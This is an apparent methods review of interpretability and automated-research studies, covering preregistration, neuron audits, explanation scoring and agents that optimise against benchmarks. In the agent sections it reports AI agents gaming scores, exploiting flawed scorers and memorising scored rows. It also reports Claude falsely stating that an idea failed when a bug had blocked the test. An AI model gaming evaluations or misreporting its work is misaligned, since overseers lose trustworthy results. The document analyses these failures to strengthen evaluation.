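Before inspecting any passages, Richards fixed the hypotheses, the number of passages, the rule for rejecting unusable planes, the statistical analysis, and what to do if certain comparisons proved impossible. The analysis would run once, with no option of adding passages if the result was unclear. Richards also set a materiality threshold, the smallest effect that would count as meaningful, at a 25% increase in holonomy (0.223 on the analysis's logarithmic scale). Each prediction would receive one of four verdicts.

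| Verdict | Condition | Prediction that received it |
|---|---|---|
| Corroborated | The whole confidence interval is above the threshold | None |
| Falsified | The whole interval is below the threshold | Active-feature planes have more holonomy than mixed planes; holonomy rises with the amount of activation in the plane |
| Inconclusive | The interval includes the threshold | None |
| Undefined | The data don't allow the comparison | Holonomy rises from random to mixed to active-feature planes |

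The main result was the opposite of the prediction. Active-feature planes had about 26% less holonomy than mixed planes (confidence interval 14% to 36% less).

Under this rule, a result counts as "falsified" whenever the interval stays below 25%, even if the effect is zero or a small increase. The reversal is therefore an additional finding. Richards slightly overstates it by saying that active-feature planes had "materially less" holonomy. A 25% increase corresponds to a 20% reduction in the other direction, and the interval includes reductions smaller than that. By the same rule, a material reduction would therefore be "inconclusive", although the evidence for some reduction is strong.

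The rule also made the prediction hard to corroborate. Richards chose the sample size to give a 90% chance of detecting a 25% increase, presumably in the usual sense of distinguishing it from zero. But a corroborated verdict required the whole interval to lie above 25%. Judging by the width of the actual interval, a true increase of exactly 25% would have led to an inconclusive verdict about 95% of the time. The true increase would have had to be around 60% to give a 90% chance of corroboration. This did not affect a result in the opposite direction, but the study would probably have failed to confirm a moderate effect in the predicted direction.

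Although the comparison was fixed in advance, it isn't a clean test of meaning. Richards points out that active-feature planes use two units chosen for their strength, while mixed planes include a unit the model isn't using on that passage. The difference in holonomy might come from how strongly the units are active, regardless of what they represent.

Richards ran more checks after the main analysis, labelled them as such and left the verdicts unchanged. One check raises a further doubt about the measurement, because carrying the reference directions around a loop can stretch and shear them as well as turn them. Differences in overall distortion explained about 40% of the variation in the gap between active-feature and mixed planes. Richards concludes that the study can't yet distinguish a real difference in curvature from this distortion.

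### When a planned test cannot run

Both authors had to depart from their first plans or leave part of them unfinished.

| Study | What the plan required | What went wrong | What the author did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayner | Separate documents in each part of the data | The data had no document identities | Gave no verdict, then wrote a new protocol for a different question |
| Mayner | 256 matched pairs per comparison | There were none | Reported no result |
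| Richards | A sample size based on pilot data | The pilot had measured activations at the wrong point in the model | Measured again on reserved passages and froze the plan again |
| Richards | A comparison of three kinds of plane at matched levels | Random planes had too little overlap with the others | Used a fallback from the plan and compared two kinds |
| Richards | A particular measure of how unusual each point was | It needed far more passages than the study had | Used a simpler measure named in the plan |

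Departures like these are common. Willroth and Atherton (2024), in a guide to reporting them, cite a review of 27 preregistered psychology studies, 93% of which departed from their plans. More than a third of those disclosed none of the changes. Willroth and Atherton also surveyed 34 journal editors, who on average viewed a disclosed departure as neutral or slightly positive but took a very negative view of one that reviewers had to discover.

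*When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* argues that deviating from the plan can make a test more or less severe, so readers should judge each deviation by its consequences. Richards's correction clearly improved the test, because the first plan had based its sample size on activations from a point in the model that didn't match the SAE.

The most important question is what the researcher knew when making the change. The Center for Open Science, which runs a registry for such plans, advises researchers to file a new pre-registration if they change a plan before collecting data. In one of its programmes, researchers could write plans at any time before they began to analyse the data, and even calculating summary statistics counted as analysis. Richards made the correction before using any of the 390 passages, so it couldn't have been a response to the result. Mayner amended the plan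 later in the project, but still before there were any test results on the language model.

A fallback in the original plan leaves even less room for choice. Richards had decided in advance to keep the main comparison and declare the three-way one undefined if the random planes didn't overlap with the others, as happened. Mayner had no fallback for missing document identities and had to design a new test. Mayner rightly left the original question unanswered, because reporting the new split as an answer to it would have suggested that the planned test had taken place.

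Both authors could have found most of these problems sooner. Anyone who opens the shuffled Pile data can see that it has no document identities, and Mayner could have counted matched pairs in the validation sequences before requiring them. Richards's unusable measure depended on estimating how 2,304 activation values vary together, which simple arithmetic shows is impossible with 390 passages. A trial run on data set aside for it would catch such failures, and the audit rules discussed later in this report allow one.

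### What a reader can check

Richards lets readers inspect far more of the process. A public repository, which also has an archived copy, contains the original plan, its revision, the selection of passages, the measurements and the analysis. Richards also confirmed that the analysed file matched the frozen one byte for byte. Readers can rerun the analysis on the published measurements or repeat the measurements, but Richards promises identical numbers only in the recorded Apple computing environment.

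Readers can test the main claim of Mayner's study themselves, because the 20 decompositions and Goodfire's decomposition code are public. With agreement of 0.99 for one measure and −0.01 for the other, even a rough reproduction should show which one works. To confirm that the protocol came before the language model test, readers would need dated copies of the protocol and a record of when the test ran, because the order can't be determined from the published scores.

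Richards's repository shows when someone committed a file, but even that record can't rule out a private measurement beforehand. The Meta-Research Center's *Multi-Stage Registration*, which proposes registering each stage of a study as it is reached, accepts that a researcher could falsely claim not to have known the results. It argues that no form of registration is meant to make lying impossible. The failed predictions are some reassurance, since an author who had peeked would more likely have adjusted the plan to succeed. But they are only indirect evidence, because a surprising reversal can also be attractive to publish.

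Neither study measures how much reusing a holdout would have inflated its result. Mayner came close by using validation sequences to choose the number of groups, but reports only the average area on those sequences, not the gap between methods. Reuse would probably have mattered little here, because the choice among the four valid numbers of groups changed the average area by at most 0.004, while the challengers lost by 0.011 and 0.013.

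In Richards's six versions of the main comparison, the estimated reduction in holonomy ranges from 21% to 29%, which gives a rough idea of how much the choice of analysis could have mattered. An author free to choose among the versions could have reported 29% instead of 26%. Someone who redesigned the planes after each result would have had much more room to enlarge the effect.

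## Neuron audits whose pass rule was disputed

Richards defined a meaningful effect as a 25% increase in holonomy before the main analysis, so readers can dispute the threshold but not whether the result met it. Researchers who count interpretable neurons need a similar rule, even if they choose the neurons at random. In autumn 2026, a dispute over such counts was partly about what the rule should be.

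In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in modern language models have one understandable job. He means the network's own neurons, not the units an SAE learns. Each neuron has two poles, its positive and negative activations. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

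GPT-2 XL, an older model, has 307,200 neurons. According to the Hindustan Times, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7%.

### What a random sample settles

A random sample of 500 neurons is large enough to estimate the pass rate for the whole network. If 70% of the sample passes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 74%. Random sampling also prevents a researcher from picking the neurons that are easiest to explain, but she still has to decide which neurons pass.

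Suppose an auditor examines 500 neurons and finds that 240 respond to one narrow thing, 130 respond to one thing with a few related offshoots, and 80 respond to two related things. The other 50 respond to unrelated things or to nothing she can name.

| Rule for "one main job" | Neurons that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow thing only | 240 | 48% |
| One thing, with related offshoots allowed | 370 | 74% |
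| Up to two related things | 450 | 90% |

All three pass rules are defensible, but their pass rates on the same neurons span 42 percentage points, while the sampling error is about ±4 points. A researcher who chooses the rule after sorting the neurons can therefore choose the headline figure. Reading more neurons would reduce the sampling error but not the differences between the rules.

### What counts as one job

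Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote that his percentages depend on choices like these. One choice is how far to look into a neuron's weak activations. A neuron that responds strongly to Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another choice is whether to count closely related idioms in two languages as one thing.

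Researchers can also define "strong" in different ways. If a neuron is active on 1,000 texts, the top 1% is always ten texts, but three or 300 texts might reach half of its maximum activation. Cammarata is somewhat against imposing one standard on all neurons, because he thinks researchers should trust each neuron's natural range. This may well be the better way to understand a particular neuron, but it makes a percentage harder to reproduce, since two people could use different cutoffs for the same neuron.

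He gives the Qwen3-32B figures without saying how many poles he sampled, how he chose them, or whether people or language models judged them. For GPT-2 XL, the Hindustan Times reports that he worked alongside modern AI tools but doesn't explain who made the final judgement. Neither account gives a written definition of "one main job" that predates the audits. Readers therefore can't rule out that he fitted the definition to the neurons, though these omissions aren't evidence that he did so or that he reused neurons.

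Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, cluster the small circuits that drive a neuron, call each cluster a "mode", and distinguish neurons with one mode, mostly one, or several. Others can apply a clustering rule more easily than a reader's sense of what belongs together, although someone still has to decide how similar two circuits must be to count as one mode. A definition published in November also can't by itself show what rule the October audits used.

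Tigges and colleagues also use random directions as a baseline. This control is valuable because people can find plausible descriptions even for arbitrary directions, as the experiment on BERT showed. A 90% pass rate for neurons would be much less impressive if 60% of random directions also passed as having one main job than if 5% did.

### A second look at the failures

Some neurons seem to have unrelated functions because the tool that describes them is poor. Cammarata says the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations often occur where "boat" is the next word. The tool did not detect this pattern because it used only the preceding text.

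Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, quotes another of the essay's examples. A neuron in a frontier model responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words there too.

These rechecks seem to have corrected real mistakes, but they can bias the count if only the failures are rechecked. Suppose a tool passes 80 of 100 neurons, and a closer reading reverses 8 of the 20 failures, raising the pass rate to 88%. If the same reading would have failed 6 of the 80 passes because those neurons have a second, unrelated function, the correct rate is 82%. An auditor can avoid this bias by rechecking a random sample of the passes as carefully as the failures.

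Cammarata estimates that about 97% of the neurons in the sets he has examined more closely are not arbitrary mixtures, considering only strong activations. He notes that these samples are relatively small. The category is also broader than "one main job", because it includes neurons with two related jobs.

### Why 1.7% and 70% are not like for like

The 2023 figure came from a different kind of test. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron. They then scored the explanation by simulation, in which a language model reads only the explanation and predicts how active the neuron will be on each word of a text. The score depends on how well the predictions match the real activations.

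A neuron with one clear meaning could therefore fail in 2023 because GPT-4 described it badly. A neuron with one main meaning could also fail if it had enough weak activations on other text to make the predictions poor. The later question, whether a neuron has one main meaning, can be answered without predicting its activation word by word.

At a rate of 1.7%, a random sample of 500 neurons would contain eight or nine interpretable ones, compared with about 350 at 70%. Better tools probably account for much of the difference, but the published percentages aren't enough to determine how much. A researcher could find out by writing explanations for the same 500 neurons with both the old and the new tools, then judging each set of explanations by both pass rules.

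The jump from 1.7% to 90% is even harder to interpret, and thezvi makes the same objection to comparing the two figures. The model changes from GPT-2 XL to Qwen3-32B, and the count changes from neurons to poles. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of passing, both would pass in only 81% of neurons. A neuron with one clear job at each pole would add two successes to a count of poles, but might fail a test that allowed each neuron only one job.

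### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Several of its example neurons still look polysemantic to him, as if each has several unrelated meanings, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

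One of Cammarata's examples shows that people can agree on what a neuron does and still disagree about whether it passes. During training, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as one function that expanded. Someone who saw the neuron only after training might reasonably count a letter pattern and a phrase about home repairs as two functions.

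Nanda also worries, according to the Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. The same neuron might do something quite different, and dangerous, when it is active alongside another neuron. A stricter definition wouldn't remove this worry. A neuron's rare uses matter most here, and an audit of its strongest activations is likely to miss them. In an appendix, Tigges and colleagues discuss a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes.

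### The case for the essay

Cammarata considers the percentages a rough guide and included them because early reviewers felt lost without a number. He cares more about why different things share a neuron. If superposition were the reason, the combination would be arbitrary and would reveal almost nothing. Cammarata instead proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron branches out into related things as it learns. If he is right, researchers can study neurons without first training an SAE to separate the concepts.

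His main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image model. When he and his colleagues first studied its last layer, they found almost no interpretable neurons. He has since trained versions of the same size on the same data, with architectural changes that help deep layers learn. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things.

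A loose definition distorts this comparison less than it distorts a single percentage, because it should help both networks. The original judgement alone would be weak evidence because he made it with poorer tools, but he recently retrained the original architecture and still found messy deep layers. A stronger test would have people judge neurons from both networks under one written rule, without knowing which network each came from.

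The essay also reinterprets a famous neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. The neuron also responds to fox faces, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share.

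The new label is more useful because it makes predictions the old one doesn't. If the neuron detects V shapes, it should respond to a paper aeroplane, which the label "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect. Researchers could test the new label with new pointed and round objects, chosen before anyone looks at the neuron's responses to them, without having to agree on whether "V shapes, including cats and cars" is one meaning.

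### Judging a neuron by its output

Another way to define a neuron's job is by what it contributes to the model's output. Using this definition, Shone and Dunlap (2026) find in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" when a prompt concerns either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the writer of John's Gospel. The neuron seems to mix computer security with the Bible when judged by the texts that activate it, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

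This result supports Cammarata's general view but doesn't confirm his 90% figure. Shone and Dunlap count cases, not neurons or poles, and they look for neurons contributing two concepts at once. A neuron that added "John" in one text and "purple" in another would never contribute both at once, although most people would say it had two functions.

### Automated scores depend on the scoring method

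Replacing human judgement with an automated score makes the pass rule explicit, but the score still depends on how researchers set up the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, ICML 2026) examines this dependence for SAE features, using a procedure in which one language model explains a feature and another scores the explanation.

The study compared four metrics. Simulation is the method from 2023. In detection, the scoring model decides which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees texts with certain words highlighted and judges whether the feature is active on those words. Purity, broadly, measures whether the feature responds only to the concept in its explanation. The study tested these metrics on the language models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B while varying four aspects of the method.

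For every metric and both models, these choices together produced more variation in the scores than SAE architecture did. So if one paper reports a higher score for its SAE than another does, the difference may come from the scoring method. Detection was the most stable metric, and fuzzing was unreliable under all conditions.

van der Ben and colleagues also found that the average score could stay stable while the ranking of individual features changed with the text collection and the examples drawn from it. Suppose five features score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on one batch of text, and the same values in reverse order on another. The average is 0.7 both times, but the best two features in the first batch are the worst two in the second. A researcher who reports the average would be safe, while one who picks the top two features and reports their scores from the first batch would badly overstate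 them. Checking that the explanations stay similar doesn't reveal the problem.

The study concerns SAE features, so it doesn't show how much the neuron audits would vary. Tigges and colleagues include detection and simulation among their tests of neuron descriptions, and they could find out by repeating those two tests on other text collections.

### Revising an explanation against close counterexamples

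A scorer also needs negative examples, on which the feature is inactive, and the choice of these examples can determine whether a label passes. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) notes that automatic explanations tend to be too broad. The paper selects negative examples by similarity, so that the sentences are close to the feature's concept but do not activate the feature.

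The unit in the invented example responds only to questions with a question word. Suppose its label is simply "questions", and a scorer tests the label on 20 sentences that activate the unit and 20 that don't. If the 20 negatives are random statements, the label predicts all 40 correctly. If 12 of the negatives are yes-or-no questions, the label wrongly predicts that the unit will be active on those 12. The score then falls to 28 out of 40, or 70%, although the unit and its label are the same.

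Ma and colleagues then refine explanations with a tree-based search, in which one explanation can lead to several revisions and each of those to more. They also divide each explanation into components, so that it can describe a feature with more than one meaning. They report that both changes improve the explanations. They don't specify in the abstract whether the sentences used to guide the revisions are separate from those used for the final score.

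If the same sentences are used to choose the best explanation and to score it, a large tree makes the final score less trustworthy. A tree with three revisions of each explanation at every step has 39 revised explanations after three steps. If all 39 were correct 75% of the time and made independent mistakes, the best would score about 89% on 40 sentences. As with variants of a feature, shared mistakes would reduce this inflation and adaptive revision could increase it.

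*NeuronScope* (2026) describes a similar loop for neurons, in which several AI agents propose meanings, break them into simpler components and revise them using the neuron's activations. Its abstract also does not specify whether the final scores come from separate examples. The agents try to list the several meanings a neuron may mix, whereas Cammarata looks for one meaning that connects them. "Cat faces, car fronts and pool tables" and "V shapes" could score equally well on the images that suggested both labels, so it would take new images to show that the list is incomplete.

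A random split may not keep revision and scoring separate when the negatives are close counterexamples. If a researcher uses "Is the shop open" to revise a label and "Is the shop shut" to score it, the second sentence is hardly new. She should put each activating sentence and all its close counterexamples on the same side of the split. She should also use the same method to find counterexamples for the final test, because switching to random sentences would make any broad label look better.

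## AI agents that refine a method against one score

An AI agent can refine a method by itself. It thinks of a change, writes the code, runs the experiment and uses the score to choose the next change. In a few days it can check the score hundreds or thousands of times, while a researcher with 40 prompts might check it five times. Agents have produced large gains this way, but some shrank or disappeared when researchers tested them in other settings.

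### Improving sparse autoencoders overnight

Chanin (2026), in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, describes an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic. Claude's task was to raise an SAE's score on the benchmark SynthSAEBench (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). The benchmark consists of artificial activations built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, as "golden retriever" belongs under "dog". Researchers can check directly whether an SAE has found these features, which they can't do with a real language model because nobody knows its true features.

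The main score, F1, combines how often a unit's feature is present when the unit is active with how often the unit is active when the feature is present. If both rates are 90%, F1 is 0.90. A second score measures how closely the units' directions match those of the true features. The best SAE in the original paper had an F1 of 0.88 and an average match of 0.78. Logistic regression, a simple classifier trained with the correct answers, reached an F1 of 0.97.

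Claude worked in "research sprints", each taking one idea from proposal to written report. Chanin occasionally edited its list of ideas. F1 rose to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, and the average match rose to 0.84. Chanin says that plenty of ideas failed, but not how many attempts this took. Training one SAE took about 20 minutes, so one GPU running nonstop could have trained about 70 a day.

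Five changes produced the gain. Claude found two of them as options in Chanin's code, one with a hint, and Chanin suggested a third. Claude took the other two from published papers without prompting. One of these papers, from 2010, describes the LISTA algorithm. In Claude's version, the SAE first estimates which units should be active, computes what that estimate leaves unexplained, adds 30% of the resulting correction and selects the active units again. One such correction worked best. With more than three, the SAE reconstructed the activations better but tracked the true features less well.

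Luck with random seeds is unlikely to explain a gain of 0.09. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each design with five seeds, and for most designs the variation between seeds was too small to see on their graphs. A shortage of test examples is also unlikely to explain it, because the benchmark can generate hundreds of thousands of samples a second. But all the samples come from one artificial model, with one set of features, correlations and hierarchies, so the benchmark has a sample size of one as a test of how an SAE does on artificial models in general. Chanin suspects that Claude "hill-climbed a bit too much" on this model, and plans to test the changes on others.

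Chanin also tried the changes on real language models, using a set of tests called SAEBench, but the results were inconclusive. The metrics are noisy and sometimes moved in opposite directions, and evaluating one change properly can cost over $1,000. The LISTA change "seems to break" at the 30% setting, and at lower settings Chanin couldn't distinguish its effect from noise. Chanin therefore warns readers not to adopt the changes yet. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed the benchmark to expose SAEs that fail even under favourable conditions, not to settle whether a change works on real models.

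In a reply to the post, Bart Bussmann wrote that his own Claude agents had worked on the same task two weeks earlier and reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different solution. Their method switches off each active unit that can be removed without making the reconstruction worse, which is about a third of them. It needs no retraining, so it should take less compute to test on language models, but Bussmann had not done so.

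Both solutions correct the SAE's first guess about which units should be active. Two separate searches led to this idea, which is some evidence that the first guess is a real weakness of SAEs. But both searches used the same artificial model, so both solutions could have benefited from its quirks. Running the solutions on a second artificial model would be an easy way to check this.

### A search with a separate test set

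In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for better probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's activations. AlphaEvolve is a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on those that score well. It tried about 2,500 probe designs on validation data, and the researchers kept separate data for testing.

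The final design had a weighted error of 2.53% on the test data, compared with 3.53% for the type of probe that AlphaEvolve started from. The improvement was useful but smaller than on the validation data. Kramár and colleagues attribute a large early fall in validation error to "climbing randomness", meaning that some random seeds happened to suit the metric. They reduced the problem by scoring each design with several seeds.

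Selection may not explain the whole shortfall, because the test data also differed from the validation data on purpose. For example, the everyday harmless prompts were all about coding in the test set but unrelated to coding in the validation set. Only the test set included harmless questions about cybersecurity. These differences could lower a design's test score even if luck had not raised its validation score.

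### Nine agents and a performance gap

Anthropic's experiment with automated alignment researchers wasn't interpretability research, but it measured how well an agent's methods transferred to other tasks. The agents had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered:

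performance gap recovered = (method's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods for predicting which of two chat responses people prefer, and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The agents also tried to game the score, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

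The agents never received the test labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore a score on a reused holdout. The researchers then tried two of the methods on mathematics and code. They also used Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, to test a method based on estimating the errors in the weak model's labels.

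| Method | Chat task used in the search | Mathematics | Code | Production model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 | Not reported |
| Second method | Not reported separately | 0.75 | Made performance worse | Not reported |
| Label-error method | 0.78 | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | +0.5 points, within the noise |

According to the technical report, the production trial used the label-error method, which had scored only 0.78 on the chat task, although the summary says the trial used the most effective method. The trial therefore doesn't show that the best method fails on a production model.

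The mathematics and code tests didn't keep the methods completely fixed either. Wen and colleagues allowed themselves to tune each method's settings for the new task, but not to add or remove components. They don't say which data they used for tuning. If they used the test scores, the figures of 0.94 and 0.47 may also be somewhat too high.

Anthropic recommends letting agents test their ideas on several datasets during the search. In the follow-up study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents optimise several safety benchmarks at once. They report that the strongest methods significantly reduced the targeted failures, such as deception and sycophancy.

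### Three reasons for a shrinking result

An agent's gain can shrink in a later evaluation because the chosen version got a lucky score on the reused set (selection bias). It can also shrink because the improvement, though real, depends on something the new task lacks. Or the agent may have exploited the scorer, raising the score without improving what the score was supposed to measure. Different tests can distinguish these causes.

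| Cause | Fresh examples of the same task | Same examples, corrected scorer | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection bias | Gain shrinks | Gain mostly remains | Gain shrinks |
| Change of task | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain shrinks |
| Exploiting the scorer | Gain usually remains | Gain disappears | Depends on whether the new scorer has the same flaw |

A fresh audit set is poor protection against a flawed scorer, because a shortcut that works on the old examples will usually work on new ones. Wen and colleagues found that such shortcuts in mathematics and code still worked on harder test questions. The main exception is memorisation. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one of two coding agents memorised the rows it was scored on, which could not help it on other rows.

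Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, used experiments to separate selection from exploitation. They studied agents that improve by rewriting their own prompts, notes and tools, in 1,030 independent runs across seven methods. They examined the largest gains that they had found or others had reported. Adding one sentence to the original agent's instructions, often about the answer format the grader accepted, reproduced a median of 90% of the gain. When they corrected the flawed scorers and rescored the same agents, the median gain fell from 17.6 percentage points to 0.8.

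Selection was the main problem on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing computer commands. Choosing the higher-scoring of two versions of an agent's instructions picked the better one only about half the time. In another test, Zeng and colleagues generated 100 versions and took the best for each task. The estimated success rate rose from 49.2% for a single version to 61.8%, but about 9 of those 12.6 points would have appeared even if all 100 versions had been equally good.

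Running the same test again can reveal part of the selection bias. In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), scores for code-writing systems fell by 5% to 7% when the researchers averaged five runs instead of using one. Averaging reduces the effect of luck that varies between runs, but finding out whether a system suits those particular problems unusually well requires testing it on new ones.

Improving a method's score can also make the method worse. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports that versions from the end of several automated searches scored close to 1.0 on the measure that guided the search but only 0.58 to 0.60 on real data, where versions from the middle of one search had scored about 0.85. Picking the luckiest of several equally good versions would leave real performance unchanged, so the later changes must have made the method worse. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*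 (2026) describes how this can happen when an average hides damage to one important group of cases. For example, a new threshold for a feature might sort more prompts correctly overall while failing on every negated question. Testing more prompts of the same kind would only reproduce the misleading average.

In the two main cases, the evidence only partly separates the causes. For the SAE changes, seed luck is unlikely, but a poor fit to language models could come from tuning to one artificial model or from differences between artificial and real activations. Testing the same settings on new artificial models would help to separate the two. In Anthropic's study, the score of 0.94 on mathematics suggests that the best method's gain was mostly not luck on the chat test set, which shouldn't carry over. The fall to 0.47 on code looks more like an effect of the change of task. The second method's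 failure on code can be explained by its reliance on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker there. The production trial changed the model, the data and the training system together, so it can't isolate a cause.

### Many cheap attempts and one fresh test

Making many attempts and then running one fresh test is a sound design. On fresh examples of the same task, the chosen version's score is right on average, whether the agent tried five versions or 2,500. The failed attempts use up only time and computing power. Chanin similarly argues that the method would be worthwhile even if 90% of the results were noise and 10% were insightful.

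Suppose an agent proposes 100 improvements and only 10 are real. A fresh test that detects 80% of real improvements and wrongly passes 5% of useless ones would pass eight real ones and four or five useless ones. A second fresh test would leave about six real ones and probably none of the useless ones.

Unattended agents can also produce gains that generalise. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, the winning program from one-hour runs did about ten times better on held-out data than the production system it replaced. Adding one paragraph to tell the agents that a held-out set existed was enough to stop the memorisation.

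Heavy reuse also doesn't always cause much overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why agents can query one validation set many times without a large gap between validation scores and scores on new data, and connects this to compression. Relatively few methods fit into a short description, so the bound on inflation given earlier stays low for them if the validation set is large. With only 40 prompts, even a short description allows too many methods for the bound to help.

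The search must not use the fresh test. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), the agent has 12 hours to improve a method, and the test data are not in its computing environment. Only the operator runs the final evaluation, after the search has ended. If the operator reported a failure to the agent and let it continue, the test set would become refinement data. Limiting what each check reveals, as the Ladder does, can slow the resulting overfitting, but Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions suppressed gaming only when the cap was about ten submissions across hundreds of hours.

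The operator must also choose the final version before the test. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) bars agents from using test scores to guide the search, but defines the goal as returning the candidate with the highest test score. An operator who took this literally by scoring every candidate on the test set would reintroduce selection bias at the last step. According to *AIRA_2* (2026), choosing submissions by test score instead of validation score raised agents' medal rates in machine-learning competitions by 9 to 13 percentage points in earlier experiments. Some of that increase is probably luck, because the same scores were used to choose the submissions and award the medals.

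A fresh test of the winner also can't recover good ideas that the agent wrongly discarded. In one of Claude's sprints on SAEs, a bug kept the experiment from testing the idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It found the mistake only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. A human or AI reviewer would have to inspect the discarded experiments to catch errors like this, because the winner's score doesn't reveal them.

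## How adversarial review finds leakage

A final score doesn't show how many versions a researcher or an agent tried, or whether the same examples shaped each one, so someone has to check the study's history. In an adversarial review, a person or a model tries to find a flaw in the study that would overturn its result. Two 2026 studies of language models that write code describe such reviews in unusual detail. Their reviewers caught other kinds of faults, but questions like theirs would also expose a reused holdout. One of the studies also reused its test tasks in a way that its automatic checks could not detect.

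### A p-value near 10⁻⁶⁵ from cut-off replies

Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, studied language models that write software tests and judged the tests by mutation testing, in which a program plants small defects in working code, one at a time, and counts how many the tests catch. One model wrote starter tests. A second model, the critic, then saw which defects these tests had missed and wrote more tests to catch them, for up to four rounds.

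Otterson's pre-registered hypothesis was that a critic from another company would catch more of the escaped defects. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the starter tests and was also one of the two critics. The other was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. In the first analysis, 217 defects escaped only with the Claude critic, and none escaped only with the OpenAI critic. If each of these defects had been equally likely to escape with either critic, the p-value would be 2 × (1/2)²¹⁷, or 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶, well below the pre-registered threshold of 0.05.

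The difference came almost entirely from a 16,000-token limit on Claude's replies. Claude wrote much longer replies than the OpenAI model, which had no such limit. When the limit cut off a reply, the software rejected the incomplete test file, gave the critic no credit and recorded a reason that didn't mention the limit.

Of the 217 defects, 32 came from a code module called packaging and 185 from one called attrition-risk-ml. Otterson raised the limit and reran packaging, and both critics' versions now caught 68 of its 69 defects. Four attempts to rerun attrition-risk-ml failed for a technical reason, so Otterson excluded it under a stopping rule written before the last attempt. The critics differed on only five of the remaining defects, all in favour of the OpenAI model, and the p-value was 0.0625. Five such defects are too few for any result to reach 0.05, so the corrected test provides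 little evidence about whether the critics differ.

Otterson's automatic checks had caught several earlier faults, but this one caused no crash or error message. After all the counted runs had finished, a reviewer found it by asking why those particular rounds had failed. The same question is useful in a steering study. If amplifying a feature makes a model write longer answers, and the scorer counts cut-off answers as failures, the feature will seem to cause failures that are really due to the length limit.

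### A fault that reviewers from the same family missed

Otterson's first full draft also claimed that the critic's rounds caused an improvement over the starter tests alone. Reviewers from the same model family accepted this. A reviewer from another family then pointed out that each version of the procedure had begun with its own newly written starter tests, which vary a lot by chance. On one module, five attempts by the same model caught 69, 168, 50, 62 and 65 defects. A version could therefore catch more defects because its starter tests happened to be good, whatever its critic did. A feature study would have the same fault if it tested two steering methods on different random samples of prompts.

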